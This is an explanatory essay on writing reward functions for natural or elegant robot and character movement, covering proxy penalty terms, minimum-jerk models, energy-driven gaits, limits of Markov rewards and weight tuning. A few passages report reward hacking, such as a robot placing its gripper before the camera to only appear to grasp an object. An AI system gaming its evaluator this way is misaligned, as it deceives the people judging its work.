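# Specifying natural or elegant movement as a reward function

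## What a reward function has to express

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk, climb and handle objects. Animators use it for simulated people and animals in films and games, whose bodies have weight and have to keep their balance. Both have to define good movement in code. Speed, distance and whether the body is still upright are easy to include because a simulator already computes them. Naturalness and elegance are harder because no accepted formula for them exists, though most people can recognize them within a second or two of watching.

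### One walking robot

A two-legged robot learning to cross a flat floor reads its *state* many times a second. The state consists of the positions and velocities of all its moving parts, and on rough ground it must also include the surroundings. The robot's computer then issues an *action*, commonly a target angle for each joint, which a small controller converts into motor force. The *policy* is the rule that maps state to action. In current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it. Running the robot under one policy produces a *trajectory*, the alternating sequence of states and actions until the robot falls or time runs out. A *clip* is a short piece of a trajectory that a judge watches as video.

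After each step the *reward function* returns a number. Suppose, to invent a simple one, that the reward is forward speed in metres per second minus 0.01 times motor power in watts. Speed and power are then the two *reward terms*, and 0.01 is a *weight*. A step at 0.5 metres per second on 20 watts earns 0.3. A step at 0.6 on 40 watts earns 0.2. Over a thousand such steps the slower gait collects 300 and the faster one 200, so training pushes the policy towards the slower gait. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, write the aim of training as

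$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \rho_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, τ a trajectory, r the reward for state s and action a at step t, and 𝔼 the average over trajectories drawn from ρ, the distribution the policy produces. Training searches for the policy with the largest J. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor just under one, so earlier rewards count for more.

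The number r is the learner's only information about what its designer wants. If the designer likes a relaxed arm swing but r contains nothing about arms, the arms will do whatever helps the robot stay up and go forward, which may be flailing. The reward also arrives separately at each step t, whereas the timing of a knee bend or the symmetry of the two legs' swing depends on the whole trajectory, as Fu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhySA*. A designer can get round this by storing some history in the state, such as how long each foot has been off the ground, but then has to decide in advance which history matters.

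### Reward and fitness

Designers care about how the trained robot walks, not about the reward total itself. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes reward from fitness. The *reward* drives learning step by step. The *fitness* is a score for the learner's entire history in its environment, and it expresses what the designer wants or, in the paper's evolutionary account, what natural selection favors. The best reward function is the one that leads the learner to the highest average fitness across the environments it may face, even if it looks little like the fitness function.

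Singh and colleagues' first example is a creature on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature gains one point of fitness for every time step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty creature cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let creatures learn under each function for lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Rewarding only being fed, the obvious copy of the fitness measure, did very poorly. The best reward function gave a slightly lower reward for being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) than for being only hungry (−0.01). Fitness depended a good deal on the size of that gap and peaked at 0.04. Some other rewards made quenched thirst so attractive that the creatures did not eat often enough.

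So even a designer who can write the goal down exactly may do badly by copying it into the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward-writing methods from the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, puts the resulting *reward design problem* in one line:

$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

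R is a reward function in the candidate set 𝓡, 𝒜ₘ(R) is the policy produced by training with R in environment M, and F is the fitness of that policy. For a robot hand, R might add up the gripper's closeness to an object, its contact with the object and the object's height. F would be the share of attempts in which the hand picks the object up.

Designers can use the formula to choose a reward function only if they can compute F. Singh and colleagues could search all 3,240 candidates because a computer counted the meals. For an elegant walk, the only F is a viewer's judgement. Showing one viewer a ten-second clip of each of 3,240 candidates would take nine hours. A second viewer might rank them differently, which would make it a different reward design problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how to evaluate behaviour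 when there is no reward function to check against, by stating the goal in ordinary language, asking a person how well the behaviour meets it, and showing the videos.

### What to do, and how

Most task descriptions say what a robot should achieve but leave out much of how it should do it, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* observes. For example, "walk to the door" specifies the destination but not the gait. People fill in the missing details without thinking, whereas a learning algorithm adopts whatever movement collects reward.

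*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a method for animating simulated characters, builds the division into the reward. A *task reward* scores what the character achieves, such as moving in a target direction or landing a punch. A *style reward* scores how the character moves by comparing its movement with a collection of examples. An animator can swap the collection to have the character do the same task in a different style. Robot engineers now divide rewards in a similar way. In *T-GMP* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to walk on varied terrain, the reward has a task part for following the commanded speed and turning rate, a "regularization" part for smooth and physically sensible movement, a style part and a foothold part.

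The division between task and style is convenient but imprecise. Smoothness is surely part of how a body moves, yet T-GMP specifies it through hand-written terms outside the style part of the reward. In a dance or a backflip, how the body moves is most of the task.

### Five senses of "natural"

"Natural" is the usual word for the desired way of moving. It covers at least five properties, and a reward for one can work against another.

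"Natural" can mean *like recorded movement*. The reward then depends on how closely the robot's movement matches motion capture of people or animals. Peng and colleagues define style this way, by example.

Natural or elegant movement can mean movement that uses little energy. The common measure is the cost of transport, the energy a body uses per unit of weight and distance. Energy use is connected to how animals move, since a four-legged animal changes from a walk to a trot at about the speed where trotting starts to use less energy. But energy use and resemblance to natural movement are separate measurements. *Human-Likeness Indicator for Robot Posture Control and Balance* (2022) scored different settings of a humanoid's balance controller for their likeness to human responses, and the most human-like behaviour did not always use the least energy at the ankles.

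*Physically plausible* is a weaker requirement. It means that the movement breaks no law of mechanics and the feet do not slide through the floor. A drawn animation can fail this test, but nearly any movement in a decent physics simulator passes it, including a robot thrashing on its back. The requirement therefore rules out very little for a policy trained in simulation.

"Natural" can also mean *expected by an observer*. Raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* scored naturalness by how closely a behaviour matched their own expectations of how to do the task. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) asks more specifically for legibility, which means that an onlooker should be able to anticipate a humanoid's goal and timing from its movement alone. Expectations vary with the setting and with the part of the movement the observer attends to. In *Defining Preferred and Natural Robot Motions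 in Immersive Telepresence* (2021), one participant who experienced a robot's motion from its own viewpoint found the speed natural for the place but the turns a bit sharp. The study concluded that there is no universal method for classifying robot motion as natural or unnatural, and that it is best to ask participants.

Elegance belongs mostly under *pleasing*. A pleasing movement may be unexpected, such as a backflip from a walking machine, and it may not even be smooth. Four AI models that Fu and colleagues tested gave higher aesthetic scores to jerkier clips, though those scores are not evidence of people's taste.

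One gait shows how much these senses can differ. In *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies*, Hafner, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot dog about the size of a toy poodle, with four motorised joints in its spine. They kept the leg patterns the same and compared five ways of controlling the spine. One kept it rigid, one replayed spine motion measured in real dogs, and three followed rules the researchers devised, including an optimised rhythm. Forty-nine people watched 18 videos, each showing three gaits side by side, and picked the most natural gait, the least natural, and the one they would most like to interact with. The researchers expected the real-dog motion to do best and the rigid spine to do worst.

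The real-dog motion came last overall and used the most energy of the five. The rigid spine, which used the least energy at every speed, came third, and the optimised rhythm came first. So the real-dog gait was natural in the sense that it resembled recorded animals, at least along the spine, and it was physically plausible, since the simulated dog could walk and trot with it. But it was inefficient, and it did not look right to most viewers. Some complained that so much movement felt robotic, while others found large movements lively. Viewers apparently did not like it either, since the votes for "most natural" and "would interact with" matched in 97.7% of cases, though this may be partly because the same person answered both questions about the same video.

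Hafner and colleagues suspect a mismatch of size, because the measurements came from beagles, small and large dogs move differently, and nothing in the videos gave viewers a sense of scale. If they are right, a reward for being "like recorded movement" must also specify whose movement, and on what body. Among the four moving spines, energy use was a somewhat better guide to naturalness. In turning, ranking the spines from lowest to highest energy use gave exactly the order from most to least natural. The two rankings were close in trotting and not much related in walking.

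### Judging and specifying

The 49 viewers could vote without a definition of "natural" because movement is easier to judge than to specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The team spent two hours writing a reward function for one, and considered the result much less elegant than a backflip trained from people's choices between clips. Peng and colleagues found that examples of natural everyday movement are common, but the characteristics that make them natural are hard to identify. Language models now do much of the work of writing reward functions, but *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* still calls encoding naturalness in the objective a hard, open problem.

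Specifying natural movement is harder than judging it, partly because a reward function has to cover much more. A judge compares two recorded clips and picks one. A reward function has to return a number for every state the robot might reach, including states nobody has imagined, and it has to work from joint angles and forces instead of an overall impression. It also has to set trade-offs that a viewer makes without noticing, such as how much extra effort a more even step is worth.

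When there is no formula for natural or elegant movement, a reward can be based on recognizing it instead, using recorded movement, human comparisons, trained models of motion quality or AI judges. These methods depend on the judge being able to see what matters. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object moved its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it, and the team had to add depth cues to the image. This trick is less of a problem for elegance, which is largely a matter of appearance. Disagreement between judges is a bigger problem. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters agreed less about naturalness than about whether the robot had done the task.

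A designer who writes the reward by hand can use only what the simulator can measure. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality the designer wants. Low motor power, for instance, is a proxy for ease of movement, but a robot can save power by shuffling, without moving easily.

Christiano and colleagues warned that a simple reward that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that maximises the reward without satisfying its designer. Scoring highly through such unwanted behaviour is called *reward hacking*. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a scripted robot that hops along facing backwards scores at least 75% on the walking task of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated exercises for humanoid robots.

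## Measurable stand-ins for natural movement

Engineers who write a reward by hand choose from a fairly standard set of proxies. Ha and colleagues list the usual ones for four-legged robots and note that no general rules exist for choosing among them. Most of these proxies are penalties for something that clumsy movement tends to have too much of, such as shaking or sliding feet. The designer measures it and subtracts it from the reward, hoping the remaining movement will look natural.

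### Terms in common use

The table shows seven terms as a designer might compute them at one time step. Air time adds to the reward, and the other six subtract from it. The symbol τ is the torque, or turning force, that a motor applies at a joint, and q is the joint's angle. One dot over q means the joint's velocity, and two dots mean its acceleration.

| Term | Formula | Purpose | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
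| Motor power | $\sum_i \tau_i \dot q_i$ | Discourages wasted effort | Straining to hold a crouch costs nothing |
| Change of action | $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1} \rVert^2$ | Discourages shaking | Standing still scores perfectly |
| Joint acceleration | $\sum_i \ddot q_i^2$ | Discourages jolts | Penalises the fast step that stops a fall |
| Deviation from default posture | $\sum_i \lvert q_i - q_i^{\text{default}} \rvert$ | Keeps limbs out of odd positions | Counts a relaxed arm swing as an error |
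| Foot slip | $\sum_{\text{feet on floor}} \lVert v_{\text{foot}} \rVert^2$ | Keeps a planted foot in place | Ignores stamping and bad foot placement |
| Foot air time | $\sum_{\text{feet landing}} (t_{\text{air}} - t_{\text{min}})$ | Encourages full steps | A foot that never lifts loses nothing |
| Left-right asymmetry | $\sum_i (q_i^{\text{left}}(t) - q_i^{\text{right}}(t - T/2))^2$ | Discourages limping | A goose-step is symmetrical too |

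Torque times joint velocity is the rate at which a motor does work. The product is positive when the motor pushes a joint the way it is already turning and negative when the motor brakes it. In a plain sum, braking at one joint cancels pushing at another, so some designers add up absolute values instead. Either way, the power term stays at zero when a robot holds a deep crouch, even if its knee motors exert high torque, because the joints are not moving. A penalty on torque accounts for this effort. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025) includes one in its hand-written reward for a four-legged robot.

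The change-of-action term penalizes changes in the commands rather than in the movement itself. If a target angle goes 0, 1, 2, 3 degrees over four steps, the term penalizes a change of 1 each time, even though the motion is steady. Ha and colleagues also list a second difference, $a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}$, which is zero for that sequence and −2 for the twitch 0, 1, 0. Neither term measures the jolt when a foot hits the floor, because it comes from the ground.

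Air time needs a timer on each foot. With a threshold $t_{\text{min}}$ of 0.5 seconds, a foot that lands after 0.2 seconds earns −0.3 and one that lands after 0.6 seconds earns 0.1. A foot that stays on the floor earns zero, as does one that the robot lifts and never puts down. Shuffling and hopping on one leg therefore both score higher than quick tapping, and the designer needs further terms to rule them out.

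In the asymmetry formula, T is the length of a full gait cycle. The formula compares the left leg now with the right leg half a cycle ago, because a walking body is not symmetrical at any one instant. *Generative GaitNet* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2022) builds symmetry into the policy instead of the reward. Its simulated human has 304 muscles, and the state includes a number from 0 to 1 for the body's position in the gait cycle. The policy learns only the first half of the cycle and uses its mirror image for the second. A body with uneven legs should walk unevenly, and this scheme still allows that.

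Even the sign of a reward term can depend on the task. In *Berkeley Humanoid*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-kilogram two-legged robot to walk with a reward that penalized vertical speed and moving the hips and knees away from their normal positions. To make it hop, they rewarded upward speed and dropped the posture penalty on the joints that bend for a jump. Terms that describe good walking may not describe good movement in general.

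### Minimum jerk

The preference for smoothness has a history in the study of human movement. Flash and Hogan (1985), in *The coordination of arm movements*, proposed that people move a hand from one point to another in the smoothest way possible. They measured smoothness by *jerk*, the rate of change of acceleration, which is the third derivative of position. For a movement of duration d, the cost is

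$$C = \int_0^d \left\lVert \frac{d^3x}{dt^3} \right\rVert^2 dt$$

The calculus of variations shows that the path with the lowest cost has a sixth derivative of zero, so position is a fifth-degree polynomial in time. A polynomial of that degree has six coefficients, and six conditions determine them: the position, velocity and acceleration at the start and at the end. If the hand starts and finishes at rest with no acceleration, the solution is

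$$x = x_0 + (x_f - x_0)(10s^3 - 15s^4 + 6s^5)$$

where x₀ and x_f are the start and end points and s = t/d runs from 0 to 1. Differentiating gives the speed:

$$v = \frac{x_f - x_0}{d} \cdot 30s^2(1-s)^2$$

The fraction in front is the average speed. The rest of the formula is zero at both ends of the movement and largest halfway, where it equals 30/16, or 1.875. A hand that covers 30 centimetres in 0.6 seconds averages 50 centimetres per second and should peak at about 94.

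The model predicts a straight path and a symmetrical, bell-shaped speed curve with a specific peak, without fitting anything to the person. Flash and Hogan reported that it matched the general features and quantitative details of arm movements in a plane. It does less well on some everyday actions. *Quantifying kinematics of purposeful movements to real, imagined, or absent functional objects* reports that when people reached for a cup or a spoon, the hand was still moving at the end of the reach, where the model predicts it will be at rest.

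The model also doesn't determine how long a reach should take. Substituting the solution into the cost function gives 720(x_f − x₀)²/d⁵, so doubling the duration d divides the cost by 32. A robot with a jerk penalty can likewise greatly reduce the penalty by moving slowly, or avoid it altogether by not moving. Smoothness terms therefore need to be combined with a task reward that requires a certain speed or sets a deadline.

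### Rival explanations of a reach

The minimum-jerk model ignores the arm's physical properties, so it predicts the same movement whether the hand is empty or holding a hammer. It also predicts exactly straight paths, whereas human paths are only roughly straight. An alternative model minimizes the squared rate of change of joint torque, summed over the movement, instead of the squared jerk of the hand. Torque depends on the arm's lengths and masses, so this model can produce slightly curved paths that change with the body or its load. *Effect of changes in the arm physical parameters* (Muramatsu, Kagawa and Ogihara, 2026) uses this model to study how reaching depends on the arm's physical properties.

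Effort is another candidate, but simple measures of it predict the wrong hand speeds. According to *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, minimising mechanical work or squared muscle force predicts speed profiles that are not smooth or not bell-shaped, while minimising jerk or the scatter of the hand's final position produces the bell shape seen in natural reaches. Minimising scatter works because stronger muscle commands are noisier, so smoother movements are also more accurate. The paper suggests that energy may still matter and that researchers have missed its role by measuring it incompletely.

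Effort costs do better when muscle activity also needs explaining. In a fast reach, one muscle group accelerates the arm, the opposing group brakes it, and a third burst guides the hand onto the target. A cost computed from hand position alone cannot predict this pattern. *Generating Realistic Arm Movements in Reinforcement Learning* (Charaja, Wochner and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that reproduced the pattern by minimising muscle commands while requiring the hand to arrive with a set position, velocity and force.

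Charaja and colleagues then compared the candidates as rewards. They trained 48 policies for a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The basic version only rewarded the arm for being quick. Other versions added noise to the muscle commands, penalties on work, jerk and effort, or both. They also varied the size of the target and what counted as arriving: being inside the target, being there at low speed, or being there with low speed and low acceleration.

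The hand's speed curve depended heavily on how the task defined arrival. When position alone was enough, the hand reached the target without braking properly, and its speed curve was not bell-shaped. When the hand also had to arrive with low speed and acceleration, even the arm rewarded only for minimising time produced a good bell. Averaged over the four target sizes, the fit to a bell curve (1 is perfect) was 0.89 for time alone, 0.88 with the three penalties added, and 0.94 with the penalties and noise together. The paths were nearly straight under every version. For this simple reach, then, defining the task fully produced much of the effect that one might have expected from the smoothness and effort terms. The researchers caution that a reach to a single point leaves the arm little freedom, and that a more complex arm or a looser target might reveal clearer differences between the rewards.

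### Gaits from saving energy

Walking leaves the body far more freedom, and an energy term can shape much of the movement. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-kilogram robot dog with a reward for going straight at a set speed, a reward for staying up, and a penalty on motor power. No term described a gait. At a target of 0.375 metres per second, the robot learned to walk. At 0.9 it trotted, moving diagonal pairs of legs together, and at 1.5 it bounced, with all four feet off the ground for about half of each cycle. The real robot showed the same footfall patterns as the simulated one.

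In simulation, the learned walk used 30.7 units of energy per metre, compared with 87.0 for a conventional controller with preset footfalls. The advantage shrank at higher speeds, where the learned trot used 41.2 units to the conventional controller's 77.2, and the learned bounce used 90.7 to its 93.9. When the team removed the energy term from the reward, every policy made the robot tap its feet rapidly, which looked unnatural and could have burned out the motors.

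The energy term was not enough on its own, as a learner may not find the right behaviour even when the reward favours it. All ten training runs on perfectly flat ground ended in tilted, unstable gaits. The good gaits came from training on slightly bumpy ground. When the researchers trained one policy for the whole range of speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at speeds where bouncing would have saved energy. They got all three gaits into a single policy by first training three separate policies and then training a new one to imitate them.

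"Natural" here means that the robot used recognisable animal gaits at suitable speeds. The team supported this with the Froude number, v²/gh, where v is speed, g is gravity and h is hip height. Biologists use it to compare animals of different sizes. The robot's Froude numbers for walking, trotting and bouncing were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 at which sheep change gait. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Froude number depends only on speed and hip height, and the researchers chose the speeds. The gait that emerged at each speed is stronger evidence.

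Moving more like an animal can also take more energy. Wang and colleagues trained one policy for their four-legged robot to imitate 4.5 seconds of recorded dog movement and another on hand-written reward terms. At 1 metre per second on flat ground, the cost of transport was 1.63 for the imitation policy and 1.08 for the other. They then added a reward for postures in which the legs can give way on landing and absorb the impact. This reward compares the shock at the foot when the joints are free to move with the shock if they were locked. The cost of transport fell to 1.33 for the imitation policy and 0.96 for the other. A recording shows where a dog's legs go but not how they absorb a landing, which the imitation policy had apparently not learned.

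### Human walking from muscle effort

For two-legged walking, Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, tried a reward with a task part and two biologically motivated penalties:

$$r = r_{\text{speed}} - c_{\text{effort}} - c_{\text{pain}}$$

The speed reward rises until the body reaches 1.2 metres per second, a typical human walking pace. Effort combines the cube of muscle activity, the change between successive muscle commands, and the number of muscles working above a set level. Pain combines the torque on joints pushed past their limits with the force on the feet above 1.2 times body weight.

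The pain penalty was meant to stop a simulated walker from bending its knees backwards past their natural limit and resting its weight on the locked joints. This takes very little muscle effort, so the walker could do it if only effort were penalised. Low effort was supposed to stand for ease of movement, but in this case it would have meant an injury.

The team trained four human models of increasing complexity and compared their hip, knee and ankle angles and ground forces with measurements of people walking. Each model's score was the fraction of the gait cycle in which its average curve stayed within one standard deviation of the human data. A flat model with 18 muscles scored 0.67 and a three-dimensional one with 22 muscles scored 0.73. The two detailed models scored only 0.50 with 90 muscles and 0.43 with 80. The measure is strict, since a curve of the right shape scores badly if it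 is slightly shifted. But the behaviour shown for each model came from the most human-like policy saved at any point in ten training runs, so a typical run would look worse. The team also used human data to help choose the weights, although not in training.

A viewer could see the remaining faults. The simpler models did not roll properly over the ankle. In the detailed ones, the leg swung less passively than it does in people. The 80-muscle model also swayed from side to side and did not reproduce the two peaks in force under the foot that occur during a human step. It ran in a simulator with rigid tendons and simpler muscles, which the researchers suspect explains part of the gap. If so, some of what looks natural comes from the body, and a better reward would not produce it.

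Schumacher and colleagues also tried metabolic energy and cost of transport in place of their effort penalty. Some of the resulting walkers used little muscle, but their movements matched the human data less closely. They conjecture that saving energy is not enough to produce a human-like gait when the learner is as flexible as a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Fixing the rhythm of the hips or holding certain joints near set angles made walking stable but not natural. When they rewarded running speed and dropped the effort penalty, many runners crossed their legs and hopped with the legs knocking together, until the team penalised collisions between body parts.

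This conclusion is less optimistic than the one from the robot dog study, but the two studies used different standards. The dog had to use a recognisable gait, while the human models had to match measured joint angles throughout the gait cycle. People also know in great detail what walking looks like.

### A backflip in four variables

OpenAI published its hand-written backflip reward as code. It is for Hopper, a simulated robot with a torso, one leg and three motors that can move only forwards, backwards, up and down. At each step the reward is

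$$r = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{vel\_act} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

*Backroll* is how fast the torso is rotating backwards. *Height* is the height of the torso. *Vel_act* multiplies each motor's command by the velocity of its joint and adds up the three results, so it is proportional to motor power. *Backslide* is how fast the robot is travelling backwards.

The bracket multiplies backroll, so the robot gets no reward for height or power unless it is turning. If the terms were added instead, it could get the height reward by standing up straight. Park and colleagues multiply terms for a similar reason, so their walker scores well only if its head is steady and its stride and speed are right.

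Suppose the torso is 1.25 metres up and turning backwards at 5 radians per second, with no power and no backward travel. The reward is 5 × 1.375, or about 6.9. Half a metre of extra height adds 0.75, and raising vel_act from 0 to 2 adds 1. Most of the reward comes from rotation. Rotation speed added up over time equals the angle turned, so the basic reward for one full flip is the same whether the robot turns quickly or slowly, and a second flip adds the same amount.

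Most rewards for natural walking penalise motor power, as Fu, Kumar and colleagues did with the robot dog, but this one increases with it. That makes sense for takeoff, since a jump needs a burst of energy and a policy that is just starting to learn may hardly push at all. It makes less sense for landing, because to land softly the leg has to give way while its motors resist, which makes vel_act negative. If the torso is still turning backwards at that moment, a soft landing lowers the reward.

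The robot did flip, so the formula worked as a description of the task, but it contains very little that could make the flip elegant. None of its terms concern a clean take-off, the shape of the body in the air or coming to rest after one turn.

### Timing, coordination and phrasing

A backflip is also organised over time. The crouch prepares the push, and the body opens before it lands. Dancers call this phrasing. A plain sum of step rewards captures it poorly, because the total stays the same if the same rewards come in a different order. Terms such as change of action compare neighbouring steps, but they cover only a few hundredths of a second.

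Studies of movement sequences run into the same problem. *Chunking as the result of an efficiency computation trade-off* models a series of reaches as groups, each with its own minimum-jerk path. Where two reaches meet, the hand may stop or pass straight through, depending on whether they belong to the same group. A slow hand may therefore be finishing a group or hesitating in the middle of one, and its speed at that instant is not enough to distinguish the two.

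Still, a reward summed step by step can produce well-organised movement. The minimum-jerk cost is a sum over instants, and the robot dog's diagonal trot came from a reward with no term for coordinating legs. In both cases, the pattern happened to be the lowest-cost way to do the task. It is harder when the designer wants a pattern that no per-step cost produces.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that Markov rewards cannot express some goals of this kind. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation, not on how the learner got there. The paper considers goals stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and finds cases of each that no Markov reward can express. When a suitable reward exists, the paper's algorithms can construct it efficiently.

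A reward function may be unable to express a preference for walking without a limp. Suppose the state records only which leg is stepping, and each step can be short or long. The designer accepts two short steps or two long ones, but not one of each. Let R be the reward for the right step, which follows the left. For two short steps to earn more total reward than a short step then a long one, R(short) must be larger than R(long). For two long steps to earn more than a long step then a short one, R(long) must be larger than R(short). These conditions contradict each other, so no choice of rewards works.

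The standard solution is to add some history to the state. If the state includes the length of the robot's last step, a penalty on the difference between that length and the current step's length solves the problem. The foot timers and Park and colleagues' gait-cycle number serve a similar purpose. Ha and colleagues report that learned walking controllers almost always receive a short history anyway, mainly to cope with delays and imperfect sensors.

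The theorem also does not establish whether elegance is one of the goals that need such help. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that the earlier proof uses a counterexample and gives no general test for which tasks fail. The paper gives exact conditions for three classes of task, including those with several objectives, but applying them requires a precise statement of the goal, which designers of elegant movement lack.

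At the extreme, a designer could store the whole trajectory and score it once at the end. The score could then take any kind of timing or phrasing into account. But the learner would get one number for perhaps a thousand actions, with no indication of which ones helped, and someone would still have to write the formula for the score.

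## Weights, scales and other free parameters

A designer who has chosen the terms still has to combine them into one number per step. The usual way is to multiply each term by a weight and add up the results:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\, r_n(s,a)$$

Over a whole trajectory, the reward is a weighted sum of N totals, such as total speed error, total energy and total shaking. *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) uses this form and points out that designers have to tune both the terms and the weights, and that there is no systematic procedure for doing so.

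### Exchange rates

The quantities in a reward function have different units, and the weights convert them all into reward. The ratio of two weights therefore sets how much of one quantity offsets a change in the other. If the reward is speed in metres per second minus 0.01 times power in watts, an extra 0.1 metres per second is worth up to 10 extra watts. Raising the weight on power to 0.02 cuts that to 5 watts.

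Only the ratios between the weights affect which policy is best. Doubling every weight doubles every policy's total reward and leaves their order unchanged, so a reward with N terms has N − 1 ratios to set. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best when an episode can end early. For example, if every step earns a negative reward and falling ends the episode, a robot can get a higher total by falling over at once. Many designers therefore add a small bonus for each step the robot stays up.

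A weighted sum also keeps each term's weight constant. The hundredth watt lowers the reward as much as the first, whether the gait is good or bad. People may not judge movement this way. For example, a slight tremor can go unnoticed, while one twice as large spoils the clip.

### Twelve weights for one humanoid

In *RuN*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk and run at up to 2.5 metres per second. A separate network, trained on recorded human movement, proposes a pose at each moment, and the policy adds corrections to keep the robot stable. The reward still includes 12 "regularization" terms, with weights from −200 to −0.00000005. The table lists the published weights next to invented readings, to show roughly how much each term would contribute to the reward in a single step.

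| Term | Weight | Example reading | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | −200 | One fall | −200 |
| Staying up | +1 | One step | +1 |
| Joints outside their limits | −2 | One joint | −2 |
| Body tilt | −2 | 10 degrees | −0.06 |
| Foot sliding | −1 | 0.1 metres per second | −0.1 |
| Deviation from default posture | −0.2 | 0.5 radians in total | −0.1 |
| Second difference of actions | −0.06 | 0.1 radians at each of ten joints | −0.006 |
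| Body rocking | −0.05 | 1 radian per second | −0.05 |
| Change of action | −0.04 | 0.1 radians at each of ten joints | −0.004 |
| Foot force above a threshold | −0.003 | 100 newtons too much | −0.3 |
| Motor power | −0.00001 | 200 watts | −0.002 |
| Joint acceleration | −0.00000005 | 100 radians per second squared at each of ten joints | −0.005 |

Joint acceleration has the smallest weight, 200 times smaller than the weight on power, because squared accelerations are very large numbers. Its penalty in this example is still larger than the penalty for power. If Li and colleagues had measured angles in degrees, every squared acceleration would be about 3,283 times larger, and a weight of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ would have trained the same gait. The weight on foot force also looks small because of its units. A landing 100 newtons too hard is penalized more than any other fault in the table except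 a fall or an overextended joint.

The weight on power is small for a different reason. The robot earns 2 points per step for following the commanded speed perfectly and loses 0.002 for running its motors at 200 watts. Changing the units would not alter that comparison. Li and colleagues chose to put almost no penalty on energy use, whereas the robot dog described earlier got its gaits largely from an energy penalty.

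The weights on tilt, rocking and default posture also reflect taste. People lean forward when they run, and a designer who liked that look could lower the weight on tilt. The weights on falls and joint limits serve more to keep the robot working. The penalty for one joint outside its range cancels the whole reward for perfect speed, so exceeding a joint limit should hardly ever increase the total reward.

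The robot can earn up to 4.7 points per step: 1 for staying up, 2.5 for following commands and 1.2 for matching the proposed pose. The −200 penalty for a fall therefore cancels out only about 43 perfect steps, which is less than a second if the policy acts 50 times a second. The robot may well lose more reward by missing the rest of the episode.

Dividing each term by its typical size could remove the effect of units, so that the weights expressed only priorities. But the typical size depends on the robot, and it changes during training as the policy improves. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, saw the dependence on the robot when they moved a reward from one four-legged robot, Raibo, to another, Anymal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. They had carefully tuned 12 terms for Raibo and used the same weights for Anymal C, adjusting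 only the torque weight for the difference in mass.

With the reward weights used on Raibo, Anymal C followed commands poorly and moved its joints far from their normal positions. A posture penalty had prevented this on Raibo, but on Anymal C it was too small compared with the other terms. Kim and colleagues measured the terms on both robots and found that several differed greatly in size, so the same weights produced a different balance between them even though the designer's preferences had not changed.

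### Curves, thresholds and schedules

Weights are only some of the numbers a designer has to choose. Li and colleagues reward speed with an exponential curve:

$$r_{\text{lin}} = 2\,e^{-2\lVert v - c\rVert^2}$$

where v is the robot's horizontal velocity and c the commanded one. An error of 0.1 metres per second still earns 1.96 of the possible 2 points. An error of 0.5 earns 1.21, an error of 1 earns 0.27, and an error of 2 earns less than a thousandth of a point. The 2 in front is the weight. The 2 in the exponent sets the width of the curve, or in plain terms how much error the designer tolerates. Replacing it with 0.5 would make the curve twice as wide, so that an error of 1 would earn 1.21.

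The width also determines where the learner gets useful guidance. The slope is steepest at an error of 0.5 and almost flat beyond 1.5, so a robot standing still when it should run at 2.5 metres per second gains practically nothing from this term by starting to walk. A squared-error penalty, by contrast, is steepest when the robot is furthest from its target.

The effect of a reward curve is easy to confuse with the effect of its weight. Kim and colleagues replaced a squared-error reward with an exponential one and found that Raibo's average command error fell from 0.498 to 0.367, while its torque use rose by about a fifth. They credit the exponential curve's steeper slope near zero. But they also raised the tracking weight from 10 to 200 and the torque weight from 0.005 to 0.03, which more than tripled the weight of tracking relative to torque. With equal weights, the two curves have almost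 the same slope for small errors, so the change in relative weight probably explains at least part of the improvement.

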